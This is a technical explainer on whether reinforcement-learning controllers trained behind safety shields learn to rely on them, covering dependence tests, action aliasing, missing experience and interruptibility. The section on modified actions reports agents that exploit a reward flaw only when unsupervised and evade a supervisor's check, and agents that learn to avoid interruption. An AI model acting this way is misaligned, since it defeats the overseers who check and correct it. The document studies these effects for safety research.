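# Do policies trained above a safety shield learn to lean on it?

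## What is a safety shield, and what counts as leaning on it?

A safety shield is software that sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes and, if the action would lead to danger, blocks it or substitutes a safe one. Engineers also call shields safety filters or run time assurance, and use them on aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and road vehicles. The controller can be a program or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

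That pilot had learned to fly mostly by flying, but many controllers now learn by trial and error in simulation, and some train entirely with a shield switched on. Such a controller might come to propose riskier actions than it otherwise would, or fail once the shield is removed. Road-safety researchers have asked a similar question about drivers since cars first came with antilock brakes.

### How a controller learns

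Reinforcement learning is the usual method for this kind of training. For example, suppose a simulated car has to reach a parking bay in front of a wall. The car's *state* at each moment is its distance from the wall and its speed. The controller picks an *action*, such as braking or accelerating. The simulator then moves the car and returns a number called the *reward*, which might be one point for every metre gained and minus 100 for hitting the wall. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the controller uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the network so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

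Good consequences means more than the next reward. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition of the quantity that the learner tries to maximise, the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.95, a 100-point crash penalty twenty steps later counts for about 36 points now. Most learners also keep a *value estimate*, a running prediction of the return from a given state. A state thirty metres from the wall at walking pace should get a high estimate, while one five metres away at motorway speed should get a very low one because a crash follows.

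The learner gets those estimates from its own experience. No one tells it the correct action for each state, as Bista points out, and its choices determine which states it sees next. A learner that has never hit the wall has no data on how bad hitting it is. The missing data does no harm as long as something else keeps the car off the wall.

### What the shield does at each step

At every step, the shield takes the current state and the *proposed action* and outputs the *executed action*. Hobbs and colleagues give it two aims, in strict order of priority: keep the system safe, and stay as close to the proposed action as safety allows. On most steps the two actions are the same. A step where they differ is called an *intervention*.

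A car that hasn't hit a wall has broken no rule, but it may already be going too fast to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule from a smaller set, the safe set, from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At 16 metres per second it needs 16 metres to stop, so it is inside the safe set. At 20 metres per second it would need 25 metres, which puts it outside. A shield has to act before the car leaves the safe set, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

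Engineers compute the safe set from a model of the machine, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. Partly for that reason, Hobbs and colleagues want a shield to add to some prior confidence in the controller rather than replace it.

Shields differ in how they change an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into masking, replacement and projection. The three kinds below follow that division, except that replacement here covers only handing control to a backup controller. In the paper, it also includes picking a random safe action.

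**Listing the allowed actions.** Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the word "shield" to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They wrote the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and computed the shield by solving a game between the controller and a worst-case environment. In one example, up to two litres per second flow into a 100-litre water tank while a valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Opening it can add six litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When this type of shield is placed in front of the learner, it provides a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner chooses one.

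*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a probabilistic shield. The software computes the chance that an action leads to an unsafe state even if every later action is the safest available, and lists only the actions whose chance is below a threshold. The sample code sets the threshold at a 5 percent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action qualifies, the software lists the least risky ones.

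Alshiekh and colleagues also placed the shield after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. The trainer must then decide what reward to give the unsafe proposal, since the environment only saw the safe substitute, a problem that the list avoids. They offered two answers. The trainer can subtract reward whenever the shield steps in (an *intervention penalty*), though this does not guarantee that the finished policy is free of unsafe actions. Or the trainer can give the unsafe proposal whatever reward the substitute earned, but then the best policy may well include unsafe proposals, and the learner "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". They concluded that the shield must stay on after training in either case. The paper that introduced shielding to the field therefore already described a policy that needs its shield, and treated this as a condition of use.

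In **backup switching**, a simple, trusted controller takes over at the last moment. Engineers call this arrangement simplex, and the F-16 system uses it. For the car, the shield checks at each step whether full braking, begun one step later, would still stop it in time. If so, the shield leaves the proposed action unchanged; otherwise, it brakes immediately. Simplex designs are common in research on automated driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the check from single manoeuvres to route commands, to test whether a command leaves the remaining checkpoints within reach.

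**Projection.** A projection shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many such shields rest on a *control barrier function*, written h, which measures the distance to danger: positive where the system is safe, zero at the edge. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this version for a robot whose action is its velocity:

executed action = the v that minimises ½‖v − p‖², subject to ∇h(x) · v ≥ −α h(x)

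In the formula, p is the proposed velocity, x is the robot's position and α is a constant that the designer picks. The left side of the condition, ∇h(x) · v, is the rate at which the distance to danger changes if the robot moves at velocity v. The right side is the minimum allowed value of that rate, which rises towards zero as the distance shrinks. The shield therefore chooses the velocity closest to the policy's proposal that doesn't use up the remaining distance faster than a fixed fraction of it per second.

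Suppose the car's action is its speed and α is 0.5 per second. The car can then approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. At 10 metres, the shield leaves a proposed speed of 4 unchanged but reduces proposals of 8, 12 and 20 to 5. The learner sees the same result for all three, which is called *action aliasing*.

Intervention counts can be used to compare how reckless policies are only if the policies run under the same shield, because backup-switching and projection shields intervene at very different rates. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained policies to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that tightens as the craft gets closer. Policies trained without a shield, but with a penalty for speeding, broke the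 limits about once per run when flown without a shield. The number of interventions per run was about one when they flew under a backup-switching shield and 135 under a projection shield.

### Three meanings of leaning

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to act less carefully because a protective measure has lowered their risk. The added risk cancels part or all of the measure's benefit.

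Most of the research on it concerns two car systems. When a wheel is about to lock, antilock brakes release and reapply the brake pressure many times a second so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Both systems act between the driver's commands and the wheels, much as a shield acts between a policy and its environment.

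The nearest counterpart in a policy is a *riskier proposal while the shield is on*. Ten metres from the wall, a policy trained with the shield proposes 20 metres per second, while one trained without it would propose 4. The shield cuts the speed to 5, which prevents a crash. Crash counts are therefore no use as evidence, and the experimenter has to record each proposal before the shield changes it.

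A driver knows that the car has antilock brakes and can change habits within a day of buying it, but a policy usually has no input that indicates whether a shield is present. Alshiekh and colleagues remark that a learner need not know it is shielded. Once training is over, such a policy responds to a given state in the same way whether the shield is on or off, so comparing its proposals state by state under the two conditions would show no difference. Detecting leaning requires comparing two policies with different training.

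*Failure when the shield is off* is a separate sense of leaning on the shield. Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if it needs the shield to behave safely and successfully in deployment, and they treat a large drop in performance without the shield as the sign of this. This report likewise uses *dependence* to mean that a policy's safety or success falls markedly when the shield is off, compared with the same test with the shield on. To check for it, experimenters run an *unshielded test*, in which they freeze the trained policy, switch the shield off and count the failures. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports such a test on 75 policies, with 100 unshielded runs each.

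A policy can fail this test without being reckless. Its steering may be slightly inaccurate near obstacles, in a way the shield always corrected. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately keeps the same shield in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoids needless overrides. A policy trained this way may trigger few interventions and still have no practice acting without the shield.

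The remaining case is *plain ignorance of the danger*. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a policy trained under a control barrier function learned to reach its goal but did not learn to avoid obstacles. A variant called CBF Decay learned the route first and avoidance later, until the shield was active on almost no steps. It would be odd to say that the first policy accepted more risk, as a driver does who follows too closely because the brakes are good. The driver knows what a collision is and trades some safety for time. The policy had no such trade to make, because driving at an obstacle had never led to a collision in its training data.

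Testing for ignorance means checking what the policy has learned about the hazard itself. One can inspect its value estimates, as *Guided by Guardrails* does at different stages of training, and see whether they drop near an obstacle. One can also start the policy close to the hazard, unshielded, and see whether it reacts. A crash in the ordinary unshielded test doesn't show which of the three meanings applies, because it fits them all equally well.

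### The four-cell comparison

Policies can be trained with or without a shield, and tested with or without one. Hamilton and colleagues report results for all four combinations in their appendix. In their docking task, the craft starts 100 to 150 metres out and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. All the policies learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and had no penalty for speeding or for shield interventions. Each cell below gives the share of runs that ended in a successful docking, averaged over ten policies with 100 test runs each.

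| Training | Backup switching: tested with shield | Backup switching: tested without | Projection: tested with shield | Projection: tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 73% | 27% | 61% | 37% |
| With the shield | 92% | 34% | 96% | 23% |

The claim of dependence rests on comparing the two cells in the bottom row. Success fell from 92 to 34 percent under backup switching and from 96 to 23 percent under projection, so both sets of policies were dependent by the definition above.

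The claim of riskier proposals is that policies trained with a shield propose riskier actions than policies trained without one, when both are tested with the shield on. It concerns what the policies propose, not how often they dock. Hamilton and colleagues did not publish the proposals, but the shield's interventions give a rough idea of how risky they were. Average interventions divided by average run length show that the backup shield stepped in on about 28 percent of steps for policies trained under it and 30 percent for those trained without it. For the projection shield, the figures were 88 and 65 percent, although the average correction was slightly smaller for the shield-trained policies. These results hint at riskier proposals under projection but not under backup switching.

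The test for ignorance compares the same two groups with the shield off, and it needs a baseline that had a chance to learn the danger. The baseline in the table had little chance, because speeding carried no penalty in either row. In the same set of runs as the backup-switching columns, Hamilton and colleagues also trained policies without a shield but with a penalty for speeding. Those policies docked 93 percent of the time unshielded, with about one violation per run, so the limit was quite learnable. Without the penalty, policies did not learn it, whether they trained with the shield or without it.

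Studies of drivers often cannot fill the whole table. Comparing drivers of cars with antilock brakes to drivers of cars without them covers only two opposite corners, because one group had the brakes both when forming its habits and when tested, while the other had them at neither stage. The comparison therefore cannot separate any change in behaviour from the direct effect of the brakes.

The top row is a baseline for the dependence figures, because a policy trained without a shield cannot have learned to lean on one. Yet in the backup-switching experiment, its success also fell from 73 to 27 percent when the shield was turned off. So most of the 58-point fall in the row below comes from losing help that this shield gives any mediocre policy. Subtracting one fall from the other leaves about 11 points that training under the shield might explain. For projection, the same subtraction leaves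 about 49 points, which is far harder to attribute to the shield's general usefulness.

The 11-point difference is also well within the noise. Hamilton and colleagues ran the two-dimensional docking task with four different shields. The policies trained and tested without any shield should have scored about the same each time, but they scored 20, 27, 37 and 47 percent. The 14-point gap between the two groups tested without the projection shield, 23 against 37 percent, is no more reliable. The 49-point difference looks more solid, since the other projection shield in the study gives 48.

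Many experiments omit one of the four combinations of training and testing with or without a shield. Yang and colleagues tested their shield-trained policies with and without the shield, but tested the ordinarily trained policy only without it. Their results can show whether a shield-trained policy depends on the shield and whether it does worse without the shield than the ordinarily trained policy, but not how much of the decline after removing the shield would have occurred with any policy.

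A baseline helps only if it is a good one. Hamilton and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons gave shielded learners easier starting positions or more careful tuning, and that almost all the claimed improvements vanished once they made these equal. The baseline may also fail to learn the task at all. In *Guided by Guardrails*, the policy trained without a shield could not reach the goal even with the shield switched on. Beating such a policy in an unshielded test would be very weak evidence that the shield-trained one had learned to avoid obstacles.

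## Why might a policy learn unsafe habits when a shield corrects its actions?

Suppose a simulated car drives the same stretch of road thousands of times. On each run, the policy picks one of two braking points before it can see whether anything is in the way. Braking early always earns 8. Braking late saves time and earns 10, but an obstacle appears on one run in ten, and hitting it costs 100. Without a shield, late braking is worth

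0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

on average, so the learner settles on braking early.

Now suppose the car has a shield with its own sensor, which detects the obstacle and slows the car in time. If the shield's interventions carry no penalty, late braking earns 10 on every run, and the learner settles on it. Training has worked as intended, because late braking is the better choice for a car with this shield. If an engineer later switches the shield off, the same habit is worth −1 per run.

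The policy can learn to brake late even if interventions reduce its reward. If every run with an intervention scored zero, late braking would still be worth 9 points. Early braking is better only if such a run scores below −10 or, equivalently, if the trainer subtracts more than 20 points for an intervention.

When a shield corrects its actions without penalty, a learner that sees only rewards also can't tell how dangerous the road is. Without the shield, late braking earns more reward only if obstacles appear on fewer than about one run in 55. With it, late braking earns more on every road, and the rewards are identical whether obstacles are rare or constant.

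Next, suppose that early braking takes no extra time, so that both options earn 10 under the shield. Without the shield, early braking would earn 11 points more, but with it, the reward gives the learner no reason to be careful. The resulting policy depends on the network's random starting weights and on which actions the learner tried first. One training run might produce a careful policy and the next a careless one with the same score, which takes more risk without saving any time.

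### Action aliasing

Real policies usually choose from a continuous range of actions, where this indifference takes the form of aliasing: the shield maps different proposed actions to the same safe one. In the earlier example of a car ten metres from a wall, a projection shield cut proposed speeds of 8, 12 and 20 metres per second to 5. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed how aliasing affects learning under two ways of connecting the shield to the learner.

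An engineer can treat the shield as part of the environment. The learner then proposes an action, receives a reward and a new state, and has to infer the shield's effect from the data. Alternatively, the engineer can build the shield into the policy as its last layer, so the training software can calculate how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes.

Take the shield as part of the environment first. Many learners estimate the value of each action in each state, written q(x, u), where x is the state and u is the proposed action. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always proposes the same action in a given state, training changes its weights θ in proportion to

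∇θ π(x) · ∇u q(x, u)

averaged over the states it visits. The second factor is the slope of the value estimate. It gives the direction in which to change the proposal for a higher return, and how much there is to gain. The first factor translates that into changes in the network's weights.

Suppose the best speed at ten metres is 4. The true value rises until the proposal reaches 4, then falls a little between 4 and 5. Every proposal above 5 has the same result, so the true value is constant from there, and an accurate estimate of it has zero slope. Training therefore pushes a proposal of 4.6 down towards 4 but leaves a proposal of 12 unchanged. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic, where "critic" is the usual name for the network that estimates values.

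When an action has more than one dimension, only part of the signal disappears. A drone's action might consist of thrust and tilt, and the safe combinations form a region on a two-dimensional chart. The shield moves every unsafe proposal on a line running straight out from a point on the region's edge to that point. The learner can still find out that it should move along the edge, but it gets no signal about how far outside the region its proposal was.

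Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated four-rotor drone held in one fixed state. They trained a value estimate on random actions and then updated a deterministic policy 50 times. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the shield in the environment, it settled on an unsafe proposal, and the executed action wasn't the best one either. In a second example, an obstacle stood between a vehicle and its goal, so the best safe action lay on the edge of the safe region. The policy again settled outside the region, but at a point that the projection would map to the best safe action. Both examples use a single state and a simplified training procedure, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often it matters.

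Building the shield into the policy doesn't remove the problem. For the car, the executed speed is the proposed speed or 5, whichever is lower, so it rises one-for-one with the proposal up to 5 and then stays there. The weight update now includes the rate at which executed speed changes with proposed speed as a factor. That rate is zero for a policy that proposes 12, so the update is again zero. At a corner of the safe region, several limits apply at once, and the signal can vanish in more than one direction.

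Markgraf and colleagues point out that the zero slope in the second set-up comes from the shield's own formula, so it is always there, whereas the zero slope in the first depends on an accurate value estimate. A network trained on a limited number of noisy samples seldom gives a perfectly flat estimate, and this imperfection may ease the problem. In their experiments, deterministic learners did have less trouble when the shield was in the environment. But because the leftover slope is an error, there seems to be no general reason for it to point towards safety.

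Markgraf and colleagues also prove that both set-ups have the same optimal value, meaning the best achievable return from each state. The proof follows the chain from state to proposed action, executed action, and then next state and reward. This chain is the same in both set-ups, although they draw the line between policy and environment at different places in it. They assume that the safe region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, so each unsafe action has exactly one nearest safe action.

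The proof turns a safe policy into one that relies on an external shield by replacing each safe action with any proposal that the shield would convert into it. For example, if 5 is the best speed to execute and the shield reduces 12 and 20 to 5, then policies that propose 5, 12 or 20 are all optimal. The theorem concerns only the return and doesn't limit how unsafe the proposals can be.

An optimal policy can therefore propose unsafe actions only where the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe region. A projection never moves an unsafe proposal into the interior, so if the best speed is 4, below the limit, the only optimal proposal is 4. In that case a fully optimised policy would propose safe actions, and the danger is that training gets stuck before reaching that point. If the task rewards going as close to the limit as possible, as racing or taking the shortest path past an obstacle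 does, even perfect training doesn't determine whether the policy proposes the limit itself or something beyond it.

Policies that choose their actions partly at random can escape more easily. If a policy proposes 12 metres per second on average with a standard deviation of 4, about 4 percent of its proposals fall below 5. The shield doesn't change those, and if they receive more reward, training shifts the policy towards them. With an average of 20 and the same spread, only about one proposal in 11,000 falls below 5. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two set-ups produce identical updates at every step for one family of algorithms that train such policies. These algorithms, which include the widely used A2C, estimate the value of states but not of actions. The proof does not cover PPO, which Hamilton and colleagues used in their docking experiments, because PPO's extra modifications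 would need a separate derivation.

### Which action goes into the record

After each step, a learner stores the state, action, reward and next state, and later uses these records to update its networks. Under a shield, the action the policy proposes can differ from the one executed. Krasowski and colleagues list four options for what to store: the proposed action, the proposed action with an intervention penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action whenever the shield intervenes. In all four, the next state and the reward, apart from any penalty, result from the executed action.

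In the braking example, late braking averages 10 whether the learner stores proposed or executed actions, because neither set of records contains a crash. If the learner stores proposed actions, late braking gets credit for all its runs, at 10 each. If it stores executed actions, the shield's braking gets credit for the one run in ten that has an obstacle, and late braking gets credit for the other nine, still at 10 each.

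With continuous actions, the choice of which action to store affects the value estimate beyond the edge of the safe region. Storing proposals produces the flat line described above, while storing executed actions leaves no data there, since a proposal of 12 is recorded as a 5. The network's output for 12 is then extrapolation, and Markgraf and colleagues note that such an estimate has no meaning outside the safe actions.

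The choice also has to suit the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* learner, such as PPO or A2C, updates the policy only from actions the current policy chose. It makes a recorded action more or less likely depending on how well it turned out, and this calculation assumes that actions appear in the data about as often as the policy would choose them. That assumption fails if the policy nearly always proposes about 12 and the record nearly always contains 5. An *off-policy* learner can use actions from any source, including old versions of the policy, a human or a shield, so executed actions suit it better.

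Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. Storing executed actions helped under a projection shield but hurt under one that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The harm was most prominent with PPO. They suggest that a random replacement is usually further from the proposed action than a projection is, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it. They recommend storing executed actions only with off-policy learners.

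The results of Krasowski and colleagues also fit the aliasing account. When the learner stored plain proposals, projection gave much lower rewards than random replacement and intervened far more often. Under random replacement, an unsafe proposal gets the reward of an average safe action. Under projection, it gets the reward of the nearest safe action, which may be almost as good as the best. A learner under random replacement therefore has more to gain by finding a good safe action itself. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the researchers also had numerical trouble with projection. They also found that several unsafe proposals in a row could leave very few safe actions, since each projection put the system at the limit again.

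A shield that lists the allowed actions leaves nothing to correct, because it sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one. If the network's raw output gives a forbidden action 98 percent and two allowed actions 1 percent each, the policy will pick each allowed action half the time. Training adjusts the balance between those two, but nothing in that state's data bears on the 98 percent. This preference never shows in the shielded policy's actions, but it takes effect as soon as someone removes the list.

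### Learners that disregard the shield

Not every algorithm would learn to brake late. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied the general case in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They describe a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem plus a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the policy. The rule can represent a shield, a human supervisor, a worn-out motor or any other reason why the executed action differs from the chosen one. The policy chooses based on the state and doesn't observe the modification, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) later made explicit.

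Three of the four methods they compare keep a table with a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each step, the learner moves the entry for the executed action towards

reward + γ × (value of the next state)

and the methods differ in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the highest entry in the table for that state. Virtual Sarsa uses the entry for an action drawn from the policy itself. Empirical Sarsa uses the entry for the action that is actually executed next, after any override. The fourth method, evolution strategies, keeps no table. It tries out variations of the whole policy and keeps those that collect more reward.

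| Method | What the finished policy is suited to |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The task without overrides |
| Virtual Sarsa | The task without overrides |
| Empirical Sarsa | Overrides at later steps, but not at the current one |
| Reward maximisation, such as evolution strategies | The task with overrides |

The first two rows are convergence theorems. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, Q-learning converges with probability one to the optimal values of the task without overrides. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also gradually stops exploring and picks the highest entry. Overrides change which entries these methods update, but not the values they move those entries towards. Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Virtual Sarsa if its equations have a solution, which they don't always. The result for reward maximisation holds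 by definition, because a policy collects the most reward under overrides exactly when it is optimal for the task with overrides.

Langlois and Everitt write that if a supervisor overrides the policy's actions only during training, "the policy should not learn to rely on the presence of these interventions". By that standard, Q-learning seems to solve the braking problem.

The theorem counts executed actions, and a shield that always blocks a speed of 8 ten metres from the wall ensures that the learner never executes it. The table entry for 8 therefore keeps its starting value. If the entries start at zero and safe speeds earn positive rewards, the finished policy proposes a safe speed. If the entries start high, which is a common way to encourage exploration, the policy proposes 8 every time, the shield cuts it to 5, and no update corrects the entry. Langlois and Everitt note that there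 is no general rule for ensuring enough exploration once something modifies the actions.

The braking example also breaks the model's assumption that what happens next depends only on the state and the executed action. The shield in the example has a sensor that the policy lacks, so it removes late braking from the record on exactly those runs that would have ended badly. If the shield missed one obstacle in a hundred, the learner would see some crashes, but the runs on which late braking was executed would average about 9.9 instead of −1, so Q-learning would still brake late.

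The result also depends on which actions the learner stores. Langlois and Everitt assume that it stores executed actions. If it stores proposed actions instead, the override becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning adapts to it. Earlier researchers had supposed that off-policy methods ignore overrides and on-policy methods adapt to them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but learns the same values as Q-learning.

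In their main experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could either complete it or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw earned one more point than completing the task in both settings. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor stopped them each time. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where the supervisor did not intervene. Evolution strategies produced a policy that completed the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

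The last policy, which evaded its supervisor, and the late-braking policy, which relies on its shield, are both optimal for a task that includes the override. PPO and A2C probably also optimise for that task when they learn from proposed actions, since they adjust the policy towards whatever earns more reward with the shield in place.

### What a certain interruption prevents

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had already studied a special case, in which a human can press a button that makes the agent temporarily follow a different policy. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to go out. The interruption reduces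 the robot's reward, so the robot learns to avoid it, whereas in the braking example the interruption saves the learner from a loss. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to keep agents from learning to "prevent (or seek!)" interruption.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the executed next action, does not. The proof for Sarsa uses a task with two states. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action B gives 0.9 and stays in the first. In the second state, A gives 1 again, but the operator may force the agent to take B, which gives no reward there. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, always choosing A is worth 2 without interruptions. Once interruptions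 succeed at least half the time, it is worth less than 1.75, while always choosing B is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to choose B and never learns what would happen if the interruptions stopped. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update from an action drawn from its own policy.

The theorems for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require the interruption to fail sometimes. Orseau and Armstrong let its probability of success rise towards one over time, but it can't start at one, because certain interruption can stop the agent from ever learning what the blocked actions lead to. In one schedule they prove sufficient, the chance of failure is a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits to the state. With the constant at 1, the interruption still fails one time in a hundred after 10,000 visits. A safety engineer training a real vehicle near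 a wall would find this hard to accept and would want a shield that never fails, but such a shield rules out the experience the proofs require.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's result on reward maximisation shows that unmodified versions of these methods adapt to overrides.

### States the learner never visits

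Aliasing concerns states that the learner visits often, but unsafe habits can also arise because it never visits some states at all. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), wrapping a shield around an environment by definition produces a new environment in which no unsafe state is reachable. A neural network still gives an output for those states, but training adjusted its weights to fit other states, so the output might be sensible or absurd.

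For some of these states, the lack of training makes no difference. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared will crash into a wall 20 metres away if it is going faster than about 17.9 metres per second, however well its policy has learned. But Krasowski and colleagues stress that a provably safe shield may reject actions that are in fact safe, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. If the designer allows for a wet road by assuming braking at only 6 metres per second squared, the shield keeps the car below about 15.5 metres per second at that distance. Between 15.5 and 17.9 metres per second, braking hard at once would still prevent the crash, but a policy trained under this shield has had no chance to learn this because it has never been in such a state.

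The type of shield affects how abruptly the training data ends at the safety limit. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection makes the learner try actions on the edge of the safe region far more often than actions inside it, because every unsafe proposal is moved to the edge. A backup controller has a similar effect because it repeats a single fallback action. A policy trained under projection may therefore have a lot of experience just inside the limit and none just beyond it. Once the shield is off, a small error is enough to carry the policy into unfamiliar states.

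By preventing crashes, a shield also changes the learner's value estimates for states it does visit. Suppose random exploration makes an unshielded learner crash on one in twenty visits to states near the edge. If each crash loses 100 points, its estimates for those states drop by about 5 points, and it learns to keep some distance. With a shield, the same exploration causes no crashes and the estimates don't drop, so the learner has no reason to keep a margin, even in states it has visited often.

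Researchers who build shields often present the missing experience as an advantage. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent in a small grid world where it had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With a shield that assumed the worst about the adversary, the agent soon reached the goal and consistently got away. They attribute this to the agent being free to concentrate on the task "rather than discovering avoidance strategies through trial and error". This division of labour is reasonable if the shield is permanent, but it means the agent may not have learned to avoid the adversary by itself.

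Training without a shield doesn't guarantee that knowledge either. In another of Pranger and Könighofer's environments, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The agent trained without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Krasowski and colleagues found that their unshielded agents also still broke the safety limits after their performance had levelled off. They claim only that such agents might sometimes know more about how the environment behaves because they have tried unsafe actions.

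A gap in experience can also make a policy too cautious rather than reckless. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a badly designed shield may have this effect because the agent never experiences certain parts of the state space. If the shield forbids a narrow but passable gap, for example, the policy may keep taking the long way round after the shield is gone. Shields that learn have a related problem. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software updates the shield from new data during training, so it has to consider actions that the current shield forbids and give up some safety to get the information.

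Aliasing and missing experience can cause the same crash, but they call for different remedies. An intervention penalty gives the learner a reason to prefer a proposal of 5 to one of 12 in a state it visits, but provides no data about states the learner never reaches. An experimenter who records every proposal in an unshielded test should also be able to tell the two causes apart. With aliasing, the first unsafe proposal comes in a state that was common in training and where the shield used to intervene. With missing experience alone, the policy proposes safe actions in familiar states and unsafe ones only after a gust of wind, a sensor error or a small mistake of its own has taken it to an unfamiliar state.

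## What happens when a trained policy loses its shield?

Yang and colleagues ran the clearest recent test of this, using the projection shield for velocities described earlier. In their simplest task, a simulated robot must cross a square room to reach a goal without touching the walls or the round obstacles. The robot, goal and obstacles start in new places on every run, but the robot always starts in a safe position. The policy sets the robot's velocity directly, so the robot can stop or turn at once.

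Four policies were trained with PPO. One had only the ordinary task rewards, one also had the shield, one had an extra safety reward instead of the shield, and one had both. The table gives the share of 1,000 random rooms in which each policy reached the goal.

| Training | Tested with the shield | Tested without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards only | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield | 98.8% | 38.7% |
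| Safety reward | not tested | 91.9% |
| Shield and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the shield alone lost 60 points when the shield was removed. More tellingly, it did 13 points worse than the policy that had never had a shield. With 1,000 test rooms, luck in the choice of rooms would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Yang and colleagues give one success rate per method and no spread over repeated training runs.

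The 51.4 percent is also a weak baseline, yet the policy trained behind a shield did worse. Hitting an obstacle lost the policy 1 point, while a single step at full speed towards the goal earned 20, so the ordinary rewards did little to discourage collisions directly.

The safety reward made far more difference than the shield did. At each step it adds

min(∇h(x) · p + α h(x), 0) + exp(−‖p − v‖² / σ²) − 1

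where p is the proposed velocity, v is the executed one, h is the control barrier function and σ is a constant, set to 0.5 in this task. The first term is zero if the proposal satisfies the shield's condition, and otherwise it is minus the amount by which the proposal breaks it. The exponential and the −1 together come to zero if the shield changes nothing, and fall towards −1 as the correction grows.

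In the earlier example, the car is ten metres from a wall and the shield cuts every speed above 5 to 5. A proposal of 5 now gets a safety reward of 0, while 8 gets about −4, 12 about −8 and 20 about −16. The car moves at 5 in all four cases, but the proposals earn different rewards, so the aliasing is gone. In the navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by 100, which makes it much larger than any other reward.

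The safety reward needs the shield's formula but not the shield itself. The policy trained on the reward alone reached 91.9 percent, and adding the shield in training raised this by less than a point, well within the noise. The shield did prevent collisions during training, and it may also have made the policy a little more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both the reward and the shield reached 91.7 percent unshielded, compared with 87.6 percent for the reward-only policy.

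### Tests on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues then used the shield and safety reward together to train walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They did all the training in simulation and ran the policies on the real robot without a shield.

In the obstacle test, the robot detected obstacles with a depth camera and received commands that would have made it walk into them. It changed its speed and direction to avoid them. In the stair test, it couldn't see the steps and had to infer them from its joint measurements. The control barrier function in this test was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high, concrete stairs outdoors, and indoor steps 30 centimetres high. On the indoor steps, a robot running a policy trained without the shield and safety reward caught its feet and stumbled.

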